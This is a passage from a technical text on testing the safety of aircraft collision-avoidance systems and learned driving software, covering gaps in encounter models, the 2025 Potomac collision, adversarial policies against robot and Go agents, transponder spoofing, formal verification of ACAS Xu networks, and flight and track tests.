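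The likelihood of the path is hard to interpret on its own. The encounter in which two aircraft crossed during the pilot's delay had a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, but any particular sequence of many random moves has a tiny probability, just as any particular sequence of 60 coin tosses has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸. It is more useful to compare the density with those of ordinary encounters from the same start. Densities also depend on the units and the number of random moves, so comparing an encounter that ends after 36 seconds with one that ends after 48 can be misleading.

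Lee and colleagues sorted the two-aircraft failures into types by hand and reported their results to the ACAS X developers. They judged all 28 failures specific to ACAS X to be operationally rare, based on expert judgement rather than a count. Recordings could test parts of this judgement. For example, in one of these failures an aircraft climbed at more than 4,800 ft per minute while turning, and an analyst could look up how often that happens. This check has limits, because the team that built the encounter model deleted radar points with vertical rates above 5,000 ft per minute.

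A plausible failure may not be one that the controller should prevent. In some of the pedestrian collisions that Delecki and colleagues sampled, the car had already stopped and the pedestrian walked into it. Other failures, such as those caused by sudden vertical manoeuvres, can be prevented only if the controller issues more unnecessary alerts.

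## Encounters missing from the data

Engineers working on collision avoidance have several times found that their tests had left out something important, either from later recordings, in service or after an accident.

### The first TCAS safety studies

The MITRE Corporation completed two safety studies of TCAS in 1983 and 1985. *ACAS safety studies* (Carpenter, 2004) describes the method. The analysts drew a diagram with an NMAC at the top and the events that could lead to one below it, then estimated the probability of each event at the bottom and combined them. They concluded that TCAS would reduce NMACs to 24.9% of the number without it. The figure was that high mainly because many aircraft did not yet report their altitude, and it would fall to 5.3% if all of them did. They put the induced part of the risk ratio at 1.8%.

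In the late 1980s, analysts ran the TCAS logic on real encounters from British radar recordings, and the results seemed to contradict MITRE's. The main concern was that TCAS might induce NMACs between aircraft under tight air traffic control. Some of these simulations apparently gave a risk ratio as high as 4. However, Carpenter believes these simulations counted passes with separations of up to 400 ft vertically and two nautical miles horizontally, and the ratio rises as the counted volume grows.

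Two of MITRE's assumptions about close encounters turned out to be too simple:

- *An aircraft is as likely to level off near another aircraft as anywhere else.* In fact, controllers often clear an aircraft to climb to 1,000 ft below another one. Suppose TCAS expects the lower aircraft to keep climbing and tells the upper one to descend past it. If the lower aircraft then levels off as planned, the upper one descends towards it. A model with too few level-offs will contain too few of these induced conflicts.
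- *The horizontal and vertical miss distances are unrelated.* Suppose that 10% of 10,000 encounters pass within 500 ft horizontally and 10% pass within 100 ft vertically. If the two are unrelated, there are 100 NMACs without TCAS. If aircraft that pass close horizontally are usually well separated vertically, there may be only 20. Two induced NMACs would then add 10 percentage points to the risk ratio instead of 2.

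MITRE had tested these assumptions and looked for problems with controlled traffic, but it checked only 641 aircraft-hours of air traffic control recordings, which were hard to use at the time for technical and political reasons. At the later American rate of one encounter every 61 flight hours, that sample would contain about ten encounters.

Carpenter had lost the original studies in an office move, so his account is partly from memory. He still considers much of MITRE's work definitive. Developers modified the TCAS logic in response to the radar results, but later risk estimates were higher. In 1993, an international panel put the risk ratio against an unequipped aircraft at about 8% if pilots respond correctly and TCAS tracks the other aircraft. A European study in 2002 put it at 22.9%, more than half of it induced. Carpenter attributes the increase partly to differences between airspaces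 and partly to less optimistic methods.

### When one crew flies against its advisory

TCAS coordinates its advisories on the assumption that both crews will follow them. Before 1993, two equipped aircraft came close to each other about once a month because one pilot followed TCAS and the other followed air traffic control. It was easy to blame the pilot who ignored the advisory. According to Carpenter, people seem to have taken the problem seriously only after a theoretical analysis showed that it could also occur when both pilots followed their advisories.

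A related weakness appeared in the Überlingen collision, where version 7.0 did not reverse its advisories when one crew descended despite its advisory to climb. Espindle and colleagues report that European modellers had discovered this flaw in early 2000, more than two years before the collision. The flaw was probably also a factor in a near collision over Japan in January 2001, which caused injuries.

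Version 7.1 allows a reversal at the right moment when both aircraft are climbing or both are descending. It also replaces the advisory "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which some pilots had misunderstood, with "level off, level off". Espindle and colleagues used importance sampling to test the new version on 500,000 encounters from the American model. The table compares their risk ratios with earlier results for the change to reversals alone, which came from tests on a European model.

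| | American model, version 7.0 | American model, version 7.1 | European model, version 7.0 | European model, new reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both crews follow advisories | 1.61% | 1.59% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| One crew ignores advisories | 9.85% | 9.61% | 23.1% | 20.2% |
| One aircraft has no TCAS | 12.46% | 12.29% | 23.1% | 22.1% |

When one crew ignores its advisories, the new version reduces the risk by about 2% in the American model, while the new reversals alone reduce it by about 13% in the European model. How much the correction helps depends heavily on how often the encounter model produces situations where it is needed. An analyst who had only the American model could easily have concluded that the flaw hardly mattered.

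The American results still favour the upgrade. With one unresponsive crew, version 7.1 prevents about 30 NMACs for every one it causes, according to the table of rates. The text gives a ratio of 3.7, which does not match those rates. Most of the improvement is in induced NMACs, which fall from 4.49% to 4.27% of the NMACs that occur without TCAS.

However, the unresponsive pilots in this test ignore their advisories and continue on the path drawn from the encounter model. At Überlingen, one crew did the opposite of what its advisory instructed. A simulated aircraft will do this only if its randomly drawn path includes such a manoeuvre at the right moment, so the test probably contains few such encounters.

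### Encounters with several aircraft

The American correlated model generates only pairs of aircraft. Billingsley, Espindle and Griffith (2009), in *TCAS Multiple Threat Encounter Analysis*, searched the same radar data for aircraft involved in two or more encounters with closest approaches within 10 seconds of each other. They found 3,803 such cases, compared with about 400,000 pairwise encounters. More than 95% involved three aircraft, and one involved seven. Billingsley and colleagues describe such cases as more frequent than originally expected but do not give the expected number.

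The American figure is about one case per 6,300 flight hours. The European study from 2002 found one per 59,000 hours in busy airspace, but it counted only resolution advisories against two aircraft in quick succession. It reached no firm conclusion about how often TCAS would cause a collision with a third aircraft, because only two of the recorded encounters provided useful evidence.

Even 3,803 cases were too few to fit a full three-aircraft model, which would need at least 22 variables instead of the 16 used for two aircraft, with about a hundredth of the data. Billingsley and colleagues generated an ordinary pair with the two-aircraft model, then used a modified version of that model to add a third aircraft, given the motion of the first. They took the third aircraft's horizontal miss distance from the recordings. The method represents the third aircraft's motion relative to the first,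 but does not directly represent its motion relative to the second.

They simulated a million encounters in which only the first aircraft had TCAS. The part of the TCAS logic that deals with several aircraft became active in 253,720 of them:

| | Second aircraft only | Second and third aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved NMACs | 39,711 | 39,327 |
| Unresolved NMACs | 316 | 700 |
| Induced NMACs | 203 | 1,055 |

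Some of the increase occurs because there are two aircraft to hit. The rest occurs because avoiding one can conflict with avoiding the other. In one simulated encounter, TCAS issued an advisory to descend to avoid the second aircraft. After detecting the third aircraft below, it issued a new advisory to stay level between them, but too late to prevent an NMAC with the third aircraft.

Billingsley and colleagues report a risk ratio of 13.3% for these encounters. It would be 2.7% if TCAS could deal with each threat separately, and 72% if it responded to only one of them. The counts in the table give a ratio of only 4.4%, and Billingsley and colleagues do not explain the difference. The overall effect on safety is probably small. If one encounter in 100 involves a third aircraft and is otherwise as dangerous as the rest, raising its risk ratio from 2.7% to 13.3% adds only about 0.1 percentage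 points to the average risk ratio.

TCAS can also create an encounter between several aircraft. Over Switzerland in September 2000, an aircraft was climbing fast towards 26,000 ft, below three others at 27,000, 28,000 and 29,000 ft. Its fast climb triggered an advisory, and the second aircraft climbed towards the third, which then climbed towards the fourth. The last two passed 400 ft apart vertically and 2.9 nautical miles apart horizontally.

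Carpenter considers this a success because TCAS resolved each new conflict. But he was alarmed that the second crew had obeyed a controller's instruction to return to 27,000 ft, possibly while its TCAS climb advisory was still active. The Swiss investigators published their findings five months before the Überlingen collision.

Version 7.1 also raised concern about such chains, because a pilot told to level off might come into conflict with a third aircraft. Espindle and colleagues could not test this with a model that contained only pairs of aircraft, so they used recorded traffic around Boston and reproduced about a quarter of the relevant encounters. The new advisory caused no additional resolution advisories involving a third aircraft.

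### The Washington collision of January 2025

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The main account is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

The jet had TCAS II, and its crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision. Airlines train crews not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. TCAS did not issue a resolution advisory because its designers had disabled them at low altitude. The limits are 900 ft above the ground when descending and 1,100 ft when climbing (Wagner, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*). They are a compromise to avoid unnecessary alerts, which would otherwise be common during routine operations near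 airports.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated this one encounter with different equipment. It ran each configuration at least 100 times and varied the errors in the surveillance data. The simulated pilots did not react to traffic advisories but followed every resolution advisory, responding to the first after five seconds and to any later one after three.

| Equipment | Effect compared with the existing TCAS II |
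|---|---|
| ACAS Xa on the jet, existing altitude limits | Traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier, but no resolution advisory |
| TCAS II on the jet, resolution advisories down to 300 ft | NMAC risk more than 65% lower |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, resolution advisories down to 300 ft | NMAC risk more than 90% lower |
| ACAS Xr on the helicopter, existing TCAS II on the jet | NMAC risk more than 50% lower |

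The laboratory used draft specifications for ACAS Xr because the system was still under development. In some runs, ACAS Xr could not issue an alert because it is designed not to alert below 200 ft. The laboratory expected a significantly greater benefit if that limit were 100 ft.

The NTSB also simulated a cockpit display that uses ADS-B position data to give spoken warnings about nearby traffic. It would have warned the jet's crew 59 and 35 seconds before the collision and told them where to look. The helicopter crew had tablets that could have displayed an alert 48 seconds before the collision, but the crew was probably not watching them, and the tablets had no audio connection to the helmets.

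Every run used the same encounter, so these results do not show how much ACAS X would reduce the risk around Washington in general. The 90% figure depends on the assumption that a crew close to landing would follow a resolution advisory, but crews descending towards parallel runways often ignore advisories to climb. One collision also cannot show how many unnecessary advisories lower limits would cause during normal landings. The NTSB recommended that the FAA first study whether lowering the limits for ACAS Xa is feasible.

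The NTSB found that TCAS had operated as designed in the collision but was ineffective because of its alert criteria and altitude limits. It also criticised the design of the helicopter route and the reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. The American and European correlated models could not have generated the collision because they start at 1,000 ft above the ground, but the altitude limits were already known, so it would be wrong to call the collision a modelling failure.

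Including low-altitude encounters in a safety assessment would still show how much risk remains because of the altitude limits. Suppose the risk ratio is 0.05 wherever TCAS can issue resolution advisories, but 10% of the NMACs that would occur without TCAS happen below the altitude limit. If traffic advisories alone prevent none of these, the overall risk ratio is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145, nearly three times as high.

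Data on these encounters was plentiful. Radar data from two helicopter routes near the airport showed 348 occasions between January 2018 and February 2025 when a helicopter and an aeroplane came within 500 ft of each other.

### Driving software on unfamiliar routes

A situation can be missing from both the training data and the tests for learned driving software. If developers test the software on the kinds of scenario used to train it, a good score may partly reflect memorisation.

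In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) measured this effect in the driving simulator CARLA. They built 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a familiar scenario and the other an altered version of it. For example, an animal instead of a pedestrian may cross the road, or parked vehicles may block the road completely. They tested seven learned driving models on each route with three random seeds.

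The models' success rates were on average 22.8% lower in relative terms on the altered routes, with individual reductions ranging from 11.5% to 31.8%. The average success rate fell from 63% to 48%. The researchers also tested a rule-based driver that had access to the simulator's exact data and that they had extended to handle the new scenarios. Its success rate fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, so most of the altered routes were possible to drive.

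The four strongest models had the most trouble when they needed an unfamiliar manoeuvre, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. On these routes, a score combining success rate and driving quality fell by 53.6% on average. Better sensors would not have been enough to prevent this, because one of the four models received the exact positions of all objects from the simulator and still often failed to stop at a blocked road. In another test, a wall stood across the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it, and all four models' scores fell from nearly perfect to zero.

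The 22.8% does not measure an increase in crash risk, because Gerstenecker and colleagues built the scenarios by hand without estimating how often they occur. They also do not claim that the results transfer directly to real roads. The tests use the rule-based driver to check that a route is passable, which can exclude difficult but passable situations. Bulat and colleagues found that this driver hit a vending machine in every run of one series, although there was always enough room to pass.

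Developers can prepare for a missing situation once they know about it. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) describes additional software that its developers extended to handle the conditions in Fail2Drive. With it, one model's success rate rose from 64.0% to 89.0%. The model's driving score also improved on held-out routes, which suggests the developers did not merely tune the software to individual routes. The software may still fail in conditions that nobody has thought to include.

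### Why the encounters were missing

The cases have four main causes, and more data of the same kind would mainly help with one of them.

| Cause | Examples | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | MITRE's 641 aircraft-hours; encounters with three or more aircraft | More recordings |
| Changed operations | New aircraft types and procedures; informal habits around Washington | Newer recordings and regular refitting |
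| Excluded conditions | Altitudes where TCAS gives no resolution advisories; unfamiliar driving scenarios | A wider scope for the assessment |
| Behaviour altered by the system | Conflicts between TCAS and controllers; misunderstood advisories | Trials with pilots and monitoring in service |

Changes in operations can make a good model outdated. Espindle and colleagues mention the growth of regional jet fleets, denser traffic and reduced vertical separation at high altitude since the American model of the early 1990s. Some changes do not appear in any official procedure. Around Washington, helicopter crews were supposed to see an aeroplane before asking to keep clear of it visually, but an Army instructor admitted that he sometimes replied before seeing distant traffic. Analysts who modelled the official procedure would have overestimated how well crews could avoid each other.

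Behaviour that the system itself causes is the hardest to obtain from recordings made before the system is in use. Version 7.0 of TCAS II introduced the advisory "adjust vertical speed, adjust" so that pilots could continue a climb or descent more slowly and still comply with their air traffic control clearance. Monitoring between 2001 and 2005 found that an unexpectedly large number of pilots did the opposite, for example by climbing faster. Radar recordings from before version 7.0 could not have contained this mistake, because no pilot had yet heard the advisory.

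## Other agents that act against the controller

A failure rate computed under the nominal distribution applies only if other pilots and drivers behave much as they did in the recordings, sometimes making mistakes but never choosing an action because it will make the controller fail. Someone who wanted to cause a collision could look for such an action and use it every time, even if it is rare in ordinary traffic.

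### Expected failures and the worst case

Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the controller fails when the counterpart behaves in way *x*. The failure rates in earlier sections are averages of *F*, whereas a hostile counterpart can aim for its highest value:

expected failure rate = Σ *P*₀(*x*) · *F*(*x*)

worst case = max *F*(*x*) over all *x* in *A*

Here *P*₀ is the nominal distribution and *A* is the set of behaviours that the analyst allows. The hypothetical controller described earlier had an overall failure rate of 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ but failed in 5% of encounters with one rare manoeuvre. An agent that always made that manoeuvre would cause failures 1,000 times as often as the overall rate. If the agent could also choose the timing and the starting position, the controller might fail in close to 100% of encounters.

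The controller with the lower expected failure rate can have the higher worst case, as in this invented example:

| Counterpart's action | Nominal probability | Controller A fails | Controller B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its course | 0.999 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Turns towards the other aircraft | 0.001 | 5% | 1% |
| Expected failure rate | | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Worst case | | 5% | 1% |

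Controller A fails about half as often as controller B in normal traffic, but a hostile pilot who always turns towards the other aircraft would defeat it five times as often. B becomes safer overall once about one encounter in 800 involves such a pilot. Analysts can't predict from recordings of ordinary flights how common these pilots will be, and their number could rise quickly if a weakness became public.

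A hostile counterpart can also react to what the controller does. The section on rare failures used *v*(*s*), the probability that a run now in state *s* will end in failure, averaged over the counterpart's next moves. For an adversary, a maximum replaces that average:

*W*(*s*) = max over *x* in *A* of the average of *W*(*s′*)

The remaining average covers whatever the adversary doesn't control, such as random sensor errors. Computing *W* exactly is impractical for most systems, so researchers usually train an opponent and see how often it wins.

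### Adversarial policies in simulated robot contests

An *adversarial policy* is a strategy trained to defeat one particular controller. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies* that when the controller is frozen, the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, because the controller is then part of the environment. They also note that developers of safety-critical systems normally freeze a controller after validating it.

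In one simulated contest, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had trained through self-play, against earlier versions of its opponent, for at least 680 million time steps. An ordinary blocker beat it in 47% of games. An adversarial blocker trained for only 20 million steps and won 86%. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

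Unusual behaviour alone did not have this effect. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so a tester who had tried only those blockers would have considered the runner robust.

Gleave and colleagues then tested a runner that could not see the blocker's position. The table shows how often each runner lost:

| Runner | Against the ordinary blocker | Against the adversary |
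|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Does not see the blocker | 78% | at most 1% |

Against normal opponents, the runner that could see did better than the one that could not, but it did much worse against the adversary. Controllers A and B showed the same reversal.

Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the improved runner. The new adversary won at least as often as the first one had originally, this time by tripping the runner.

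### Attacks on Go programs and later defences

Go programs are a harder target because they play far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which also learned through self-play. Their adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

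Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, which the adversary then captures. Human experts have learned to beat KataGo this way without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer added positions from this attack to the program's training, and the original adversary stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained that adversary further against the defended program, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. They also tried nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a program built on a different type of neural network. New adversaries beat all three defences:

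| Defended program | Kind of attack | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |

64 search steps are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level. More search helps KataGo resist attack. According to *Beyond the Board* (2024), which summarizes the same research, the adversary with a 65% win rate won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 steps. The newly trained adversary in the fourth row needed less than 5% of the computing power that went into the defended program.

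Testing a defence only against an old attack can make it look much better than it is. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report that a new network design reduced the success rate of the ring attack from 70% to 24%. They measured this on 24 existing games and did not train an adversary against the new design, so a newly trained adversary could succeed more often.

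More recent work on other games gives mixed results. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes a Liar's Poker program that became harder to exploit with more self-play. Opponents trained to beat the program gained about 1.0 units per round against an early version but only about 0.25 against later ones. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that it is hard to produce unexploitable strategies for the fighting game Street Fighter with current training methods. Human players could beat the trained programs fairly consistently with a few well-timed low kicks. *GARIP* (2026) proposes a better form of self-play, but a freshly trained opponent can still exploit the resulting program.

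Training against a learned attacker can also leave a controller vulnerable to other attackers. *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on training humanoid robots, warns that when the robot and attacker learn together, the attacker may stay weak and the robot may learn to resist only that attacker. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), retrained controllers lost their robustness again when the attackers were also retrained and the number of attackers changed.

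None of these experiments measured a success rate for attacks on aircraft or cars, but they show that a controller can perform extremely well on average and still do very badly in the worst case. Gleave and colleagues found their attack much less effective on four-legged robots, where the opponent controls fewer of the numbers that the victim observes. If this pattern holds elsewhere, an ACAS Xu network with five inputs may be harder to attack than driving software that processes camera images. The worst case is at least as bad as the failures a trained adversary finds, and it may be worse because a stronger adversary may exist.

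### Unauthenticated data about other aircraft

An attacker who can give the controller false information may not need to fly near anyone. TCAS II and ACAS X both rely on transponder signals that carry no proof of who sent them. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) calls this a critical security concern for TCAS and states that the ACAS X tables "assume honest surveillance". It cites simulations in which false data triggered unwarranted advisories in about 44% of encounters.

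CISA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, a January 2025 advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, describes two vulnerabilities that can be exploited in a laboratory. CISA considers exploitation outside the laboratory unlikely because it requires very specific conditions, and the agency knew of no such case at the time. Moving to ACAS X or a newer transponder fixes one vulnerability, but the other had no fix.

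Katz and colleagues note that a collision-avoidance system must check another aircraft's broadcast position by interrogating its transponder before using that position. This catches many errors, but the transponder's reply, like the broadcast, is not authenticated. The safety studies described earlier don't cover deliberate falsification, because their simulated sensor errors are random. An analyst would learn little about deliberately chosen errors by adding more random ones.

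### What was proved about the ACAS Xu networks

Training an adversary can reveal a weakness, whereas formal verification can prove that a particular kind of failure is impossible. *Reluplex* (2017) applies formal verification to the 45 small neural networks that compress the ACAS Xu table.

Each network contains 300 units that output zero or their input, whichever is larger. Once we know which units output zero, the rest of the calculation is linear and easy to check. For example, a network with one unit might output max(0, *x* − 2) + 1 for *x* between 0 and 3. To prove that the output never exceeds 2.5, the program checks two cases. If *x* is below 2, the output is 1. Otherwise it is *x* − 1, which is at most 2. With 300 units there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, but Reluplex can rule out most of them without examining each one.

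The program looks for an input that breaks a stated property. If it can show that there is none, the property holds for every input in the range, including those that no simulation has tried. The researchers checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores well | 45 | Proved for 41, unfinished for 4 |
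| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| Consistent advice in a specific region (four properties) | 1 each | Proved for all |
| With a large vertical separation, no strong turn | 1 | Unfinished |
| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", either "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

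The researchers judged the 35 violations in the second row acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The violation in the last row was a real discrepancy from the original table. Simulations had already shown it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) reports that two of the 45 networks violate one of the properties for an intruder directly ahead. This doesn't contradict the earlier Reluplex result if those two are among the three networks that the Reluplex researchers did not test for that property. They may have excluded the three deliberately, because each property specifies which networks it applies to. Reluplex rounds numbers during its calculations, and the researchers acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors don't guarantee a correct result.

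### From a network's output to separation in flight

Even a flawless proof of these properties would not show that the aircraft stay apart. If the intruder is directly ahead, the network could alternate between "weak left" and "weak right" every second. It would satisfy the property because it never advises "clear of conflict", but the turns would cancel out and the aircraft would fly almost straight at the intruder.

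Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties "only sanity checks". To prove separation, they combine the network with a model of how both aircraft move:

1. Start with a set of possible situations and divide it into small regions.
2. For each region, use a verification program to find every advisory that the network could give there.
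3. For each of those advisories, calculate every situation that the aircraft could reach one second later, given limits on how they can accelerate or turn.
4. Repeat for the following seconds. If no NMAC is reachable, the system is safe within those limits.

The method deliberately overestimates what the aircraft can reach. A proof of safety is therefore valid, but a failed proof does not necessarily mean that a collision is possible.

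Julian and Kochenderfer applied the method to two simplified systems inspired by early versions of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu, and proved that networks of both kinds can be safe. The analysis of vertical advisories covers only intruders in level flight. The model for turns fixes the speeds of both aircraft and lets the intruder turn at up to 1 degree per second, but in one of the ACAS X failures that Lee and colleagues found, an aircraft turned at about 4.5 degrees per second. When Julian and Kochenderfer relaxed the limits on aircraft motion, some encounters became potentially unsafe.

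Other proofs model flight as a *hybrid system*, in which an aircraft moves continuously while its advisories change in discrete steps. The first such proof for ACAS X, published in 2015, assumed that the intruder kept a constant velocity. A proof with that assumption does not cover a hostile pilot who turns or changes speed. It also does not cover a crew that ignores the advisory, unless the model includes that possibility.

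### Choosing limits for the adversary

If the intruder can only fly straight and level, almost any reasonable controller will pass the test. If it can do anything an aircraft can do, every controller may fail. Suppose two aircraft are level at the same altitude, and one gets an advisory to climb at speed *v*. It accelerates at *a*₁, and the hostile aircraft copies the climb after a delay *D*, with a lower acceleration *a*₂. Once both are climbing at *v*, their vertical separation is

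*v*²/2 · (1/*a*₂ − 1/*a*₁) + *vD*

For a climb of 1,500 ft per minute, *v* is 25 ft per second. Let *a*₁ be a quarter of *g* and *a*₂ an eighth of *g*, the intruder limit that Julian and Kochenderfer used to compute their table for vertical advisories. If the hostile pilot reacts at the same moment, the separation is about 40 ft, well inside the 100 ft limit for an NMAC. If the pilot reacts five seconds later and cannot climb faster than 1,500 ft per minute, the separation is about 165 ft, so whether the controller passes depends on the assumed delay and speed limit.

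One way to make the test fairer is to count only failures that a reasonable alternative would have avoided. Tseng and colleagues do something similar in Go, where they look for losing blunders that a human would not make. For a collision-avoidance system, the analyst could compare the controller with a reference controller in the same situations:

avoidable risk = max over *x* in *A* of [*F*(*x*) with the controller − *F*(*x*) with the reference]

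If an oncoming driver swerves too late for anyone to react, the tested controller and the reference controller both fail, and the difference between their results is zero. But a weak reference will also fail in difficult situations that a better controller could handle, and the test will not count the tested controller's failures in those situations.

Another option is to limit the adversary's resources. Tseng and colleagues measure the computing power needed to train a winning adversary. An analyst could report how many simulated encounters an attacker needs to find a reliable attack. This figure may become outdated, since training methods improve and attackers can share them. The Go attack also worked against other programs without further training.

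An analyst could also require the adversary's behaviour to be reasonably likely under the nominal distribution, as adaptive stress testing does by rewarding probable moves. This constraint suits a search for accidents caused by unlucky but ordinary behaviour, but it works poorly for modelling a deliberate attacker, who can choose a very rare manoeuvre as easily as a common one.

### Does worst-case testing make controllers too cautious?

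A controller that treats every nearby aircraft as hostile would alert constantly, and crews would learn to distrust it. Ghazanfari and colleagues report that repeated false alerts have led crews to switch to a mode that gives no resolution advisories. A controller designed to resist attackers could therefore leave its crew less protected on ordinary flights.

Research on proofs and adversaries provides some evidence of this trade-off. When looser limits on aircraft motion made encounters potentially unsafe, one of Julian and Kochenderfer's remedies was to reduce the penalty for alerting, which makes alerts more frequent. Gleave and colleagues trained one runner against both the adversary and the ordinary blocker. The runner resisted the original adversary, but the ordinary blocker's win rate against it rose from 48% to 57%.

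A controller can sometimes be made more robust with little loss of performance. Wang and colleagues first found an attack that tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. They blocked it with a simple rule about when the program may pass, and the modified version still won about 46% of its games against the original. A narrow fix for a known weakness may therefore be worthwhile even if attacks are very rare.

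Developers can also use the worst case as a constraint, by looking for the controller with the fewest expected failures and unnecessary alerts among those whose avoidable risk stays below a chosen limit. In the two-action example, a 2% limit would rule out controller A, while a 10% limit would allow it. The limit should depend on how likely an attack is and how much ordinary safety the developers would give up to resist it.

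Some ways of exploiting a driving controller are not safety failures. Gleave and colleagues note that even the best driving policy may be exploitable, because driving requires cooperation. If a car always stops for pedestrians, someone can delay it by repeatedly stepping into the road. A test that counted the delay as a failure would reward a car for stopping less readily.

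## Flight tests, track tests and monitoring after approval

Physical tests can reveal errors in the simulation that extra simulated runs would only repeat. A simulator contains only the sensor faults its developers thought of, whereas a real transponder or brake can behave in ways they did not expect. But physical tests are slow, and testers cannot stage the most dangerous encounters with people on board.

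The number of tests limits what they can reveal. An error that affects every encounter, such as a simulated tracker that responds too quickly, will show up in the first few flights. The developers of ACAS Xa staged 279 encounters, and a fault that affects one encounter in 1,000 has only a 24% chance of appearing in that many.

### Flying ACAS Xa

Crews flew those 279 scripted encounters in two major developmental tests. According to Katz and colleagues, such tests use only geometries in which the aircraft can stay safely apart. The absence of NMACs is therefore no evidence of how often they would occur in service. The developers used the flight data to update and validate their simulation tools. They also learned what pilots thought of the alerts and found several performance problems to fix.

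In the next stage, an operational evaluation, crews flew with ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months and encountered whatever traffic was there. The results appear in the minutes of RTCA's *Special Committee 147* (2018), which writes the American standard for these systems. In 392 flights and 642 hours, the crews had 1,333 encounters in which the system gave a traffic advisory or should have done. In 67 of these, it also gave a resolution advisory.

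The evaluation led to changes in the traffic-advisory logic and in the software that tracks other aircraft. Feedback after one encounter was that the traffic advisory could have come sooner, and the timing improved when the developers reran the encounter with a later version of the logic. In another case, the other aircraft had faulty equipment that its new owner did not know about. ACAS Xa handled this correctly, but a developer might not have thought to simulate it.

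The evaluation team identified six potential problems with the logic, and the developers resolved all of them. If each had appeared only once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter would reveal a new problem would be 6/1,333, or about one in 220. So the evaluation may have ended before finding all the problems of this kind.

The 642 hours could provide very little evidence about collision risk. Even if no NMAC occurred, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be one per 214 hours. The advisory rate also cannot be applied to ordinary service. The crews had a resolution advisory about every ten hours, compared with one encounter with an advisory per 8,300 hours in European radar data. The crews presumably flew mostly in busy airspace.

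Operational testing also tends to reveal nuisances sooner than dangers. Katz and colleagues report that an earlier trial of TCAS led its developers to raise the altitude below which it stops alerting. Unwanted alerts near airports are common enough to appear in a trial, but collisions that a low-altitude alert would have prevented are almost certainly too rare. After the 2025 Washington collision, the NTSB asked the FAA to study whether these altitude limits could be lowered for ACAS Xa.

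### A Tesla and a Lincoln at Mcity

Liu and colleagues tested two cars on the Mcity test track, mainly to show that their methods work outside a simulator. The first was a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5. They tested how it reacted to a car turning left across its path and to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

A dummy car and a dummy child stood in for the other road users. Each rode on a flat robotic platform, low enough for the Tesla to drive over without damage. The test equipment used satellite positioning to start each encounter at the planned distance and speed. It sent no information to the Tesla, which had to rely on its own sensors. The Tesla drove at about 20 mph and passed all ten cases, five for each skill.

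After five passes, each skill could have a collision probability of up to 45% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the probability is below 1% would take 299 collision-free runs, and the result would still apply only to the chosen cases.

The ten runs can still rule out very poor performance. In simulation, Autoware collided in 56% of its left-turn runs and 79% of its pedestrian runs. A car that collided that often would have less than a 2% chance of passing five left-turn cases and about a 0.04% chance of passing five pedestrian cases. The comparison is rough because the cases were not identical and the simulated Autoware received perfect information about other road users.

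The second car, a Lincoln MKZ controlled by Autoware, drove alone on the real track while a computer simulated the other traffic. The virtual drivers responded to the Lincoln's real position, and Autoware responded to theirs. The team again gave Autoware exact positions, although the track's equipment can also insert the virtual vehicles into the camera images.

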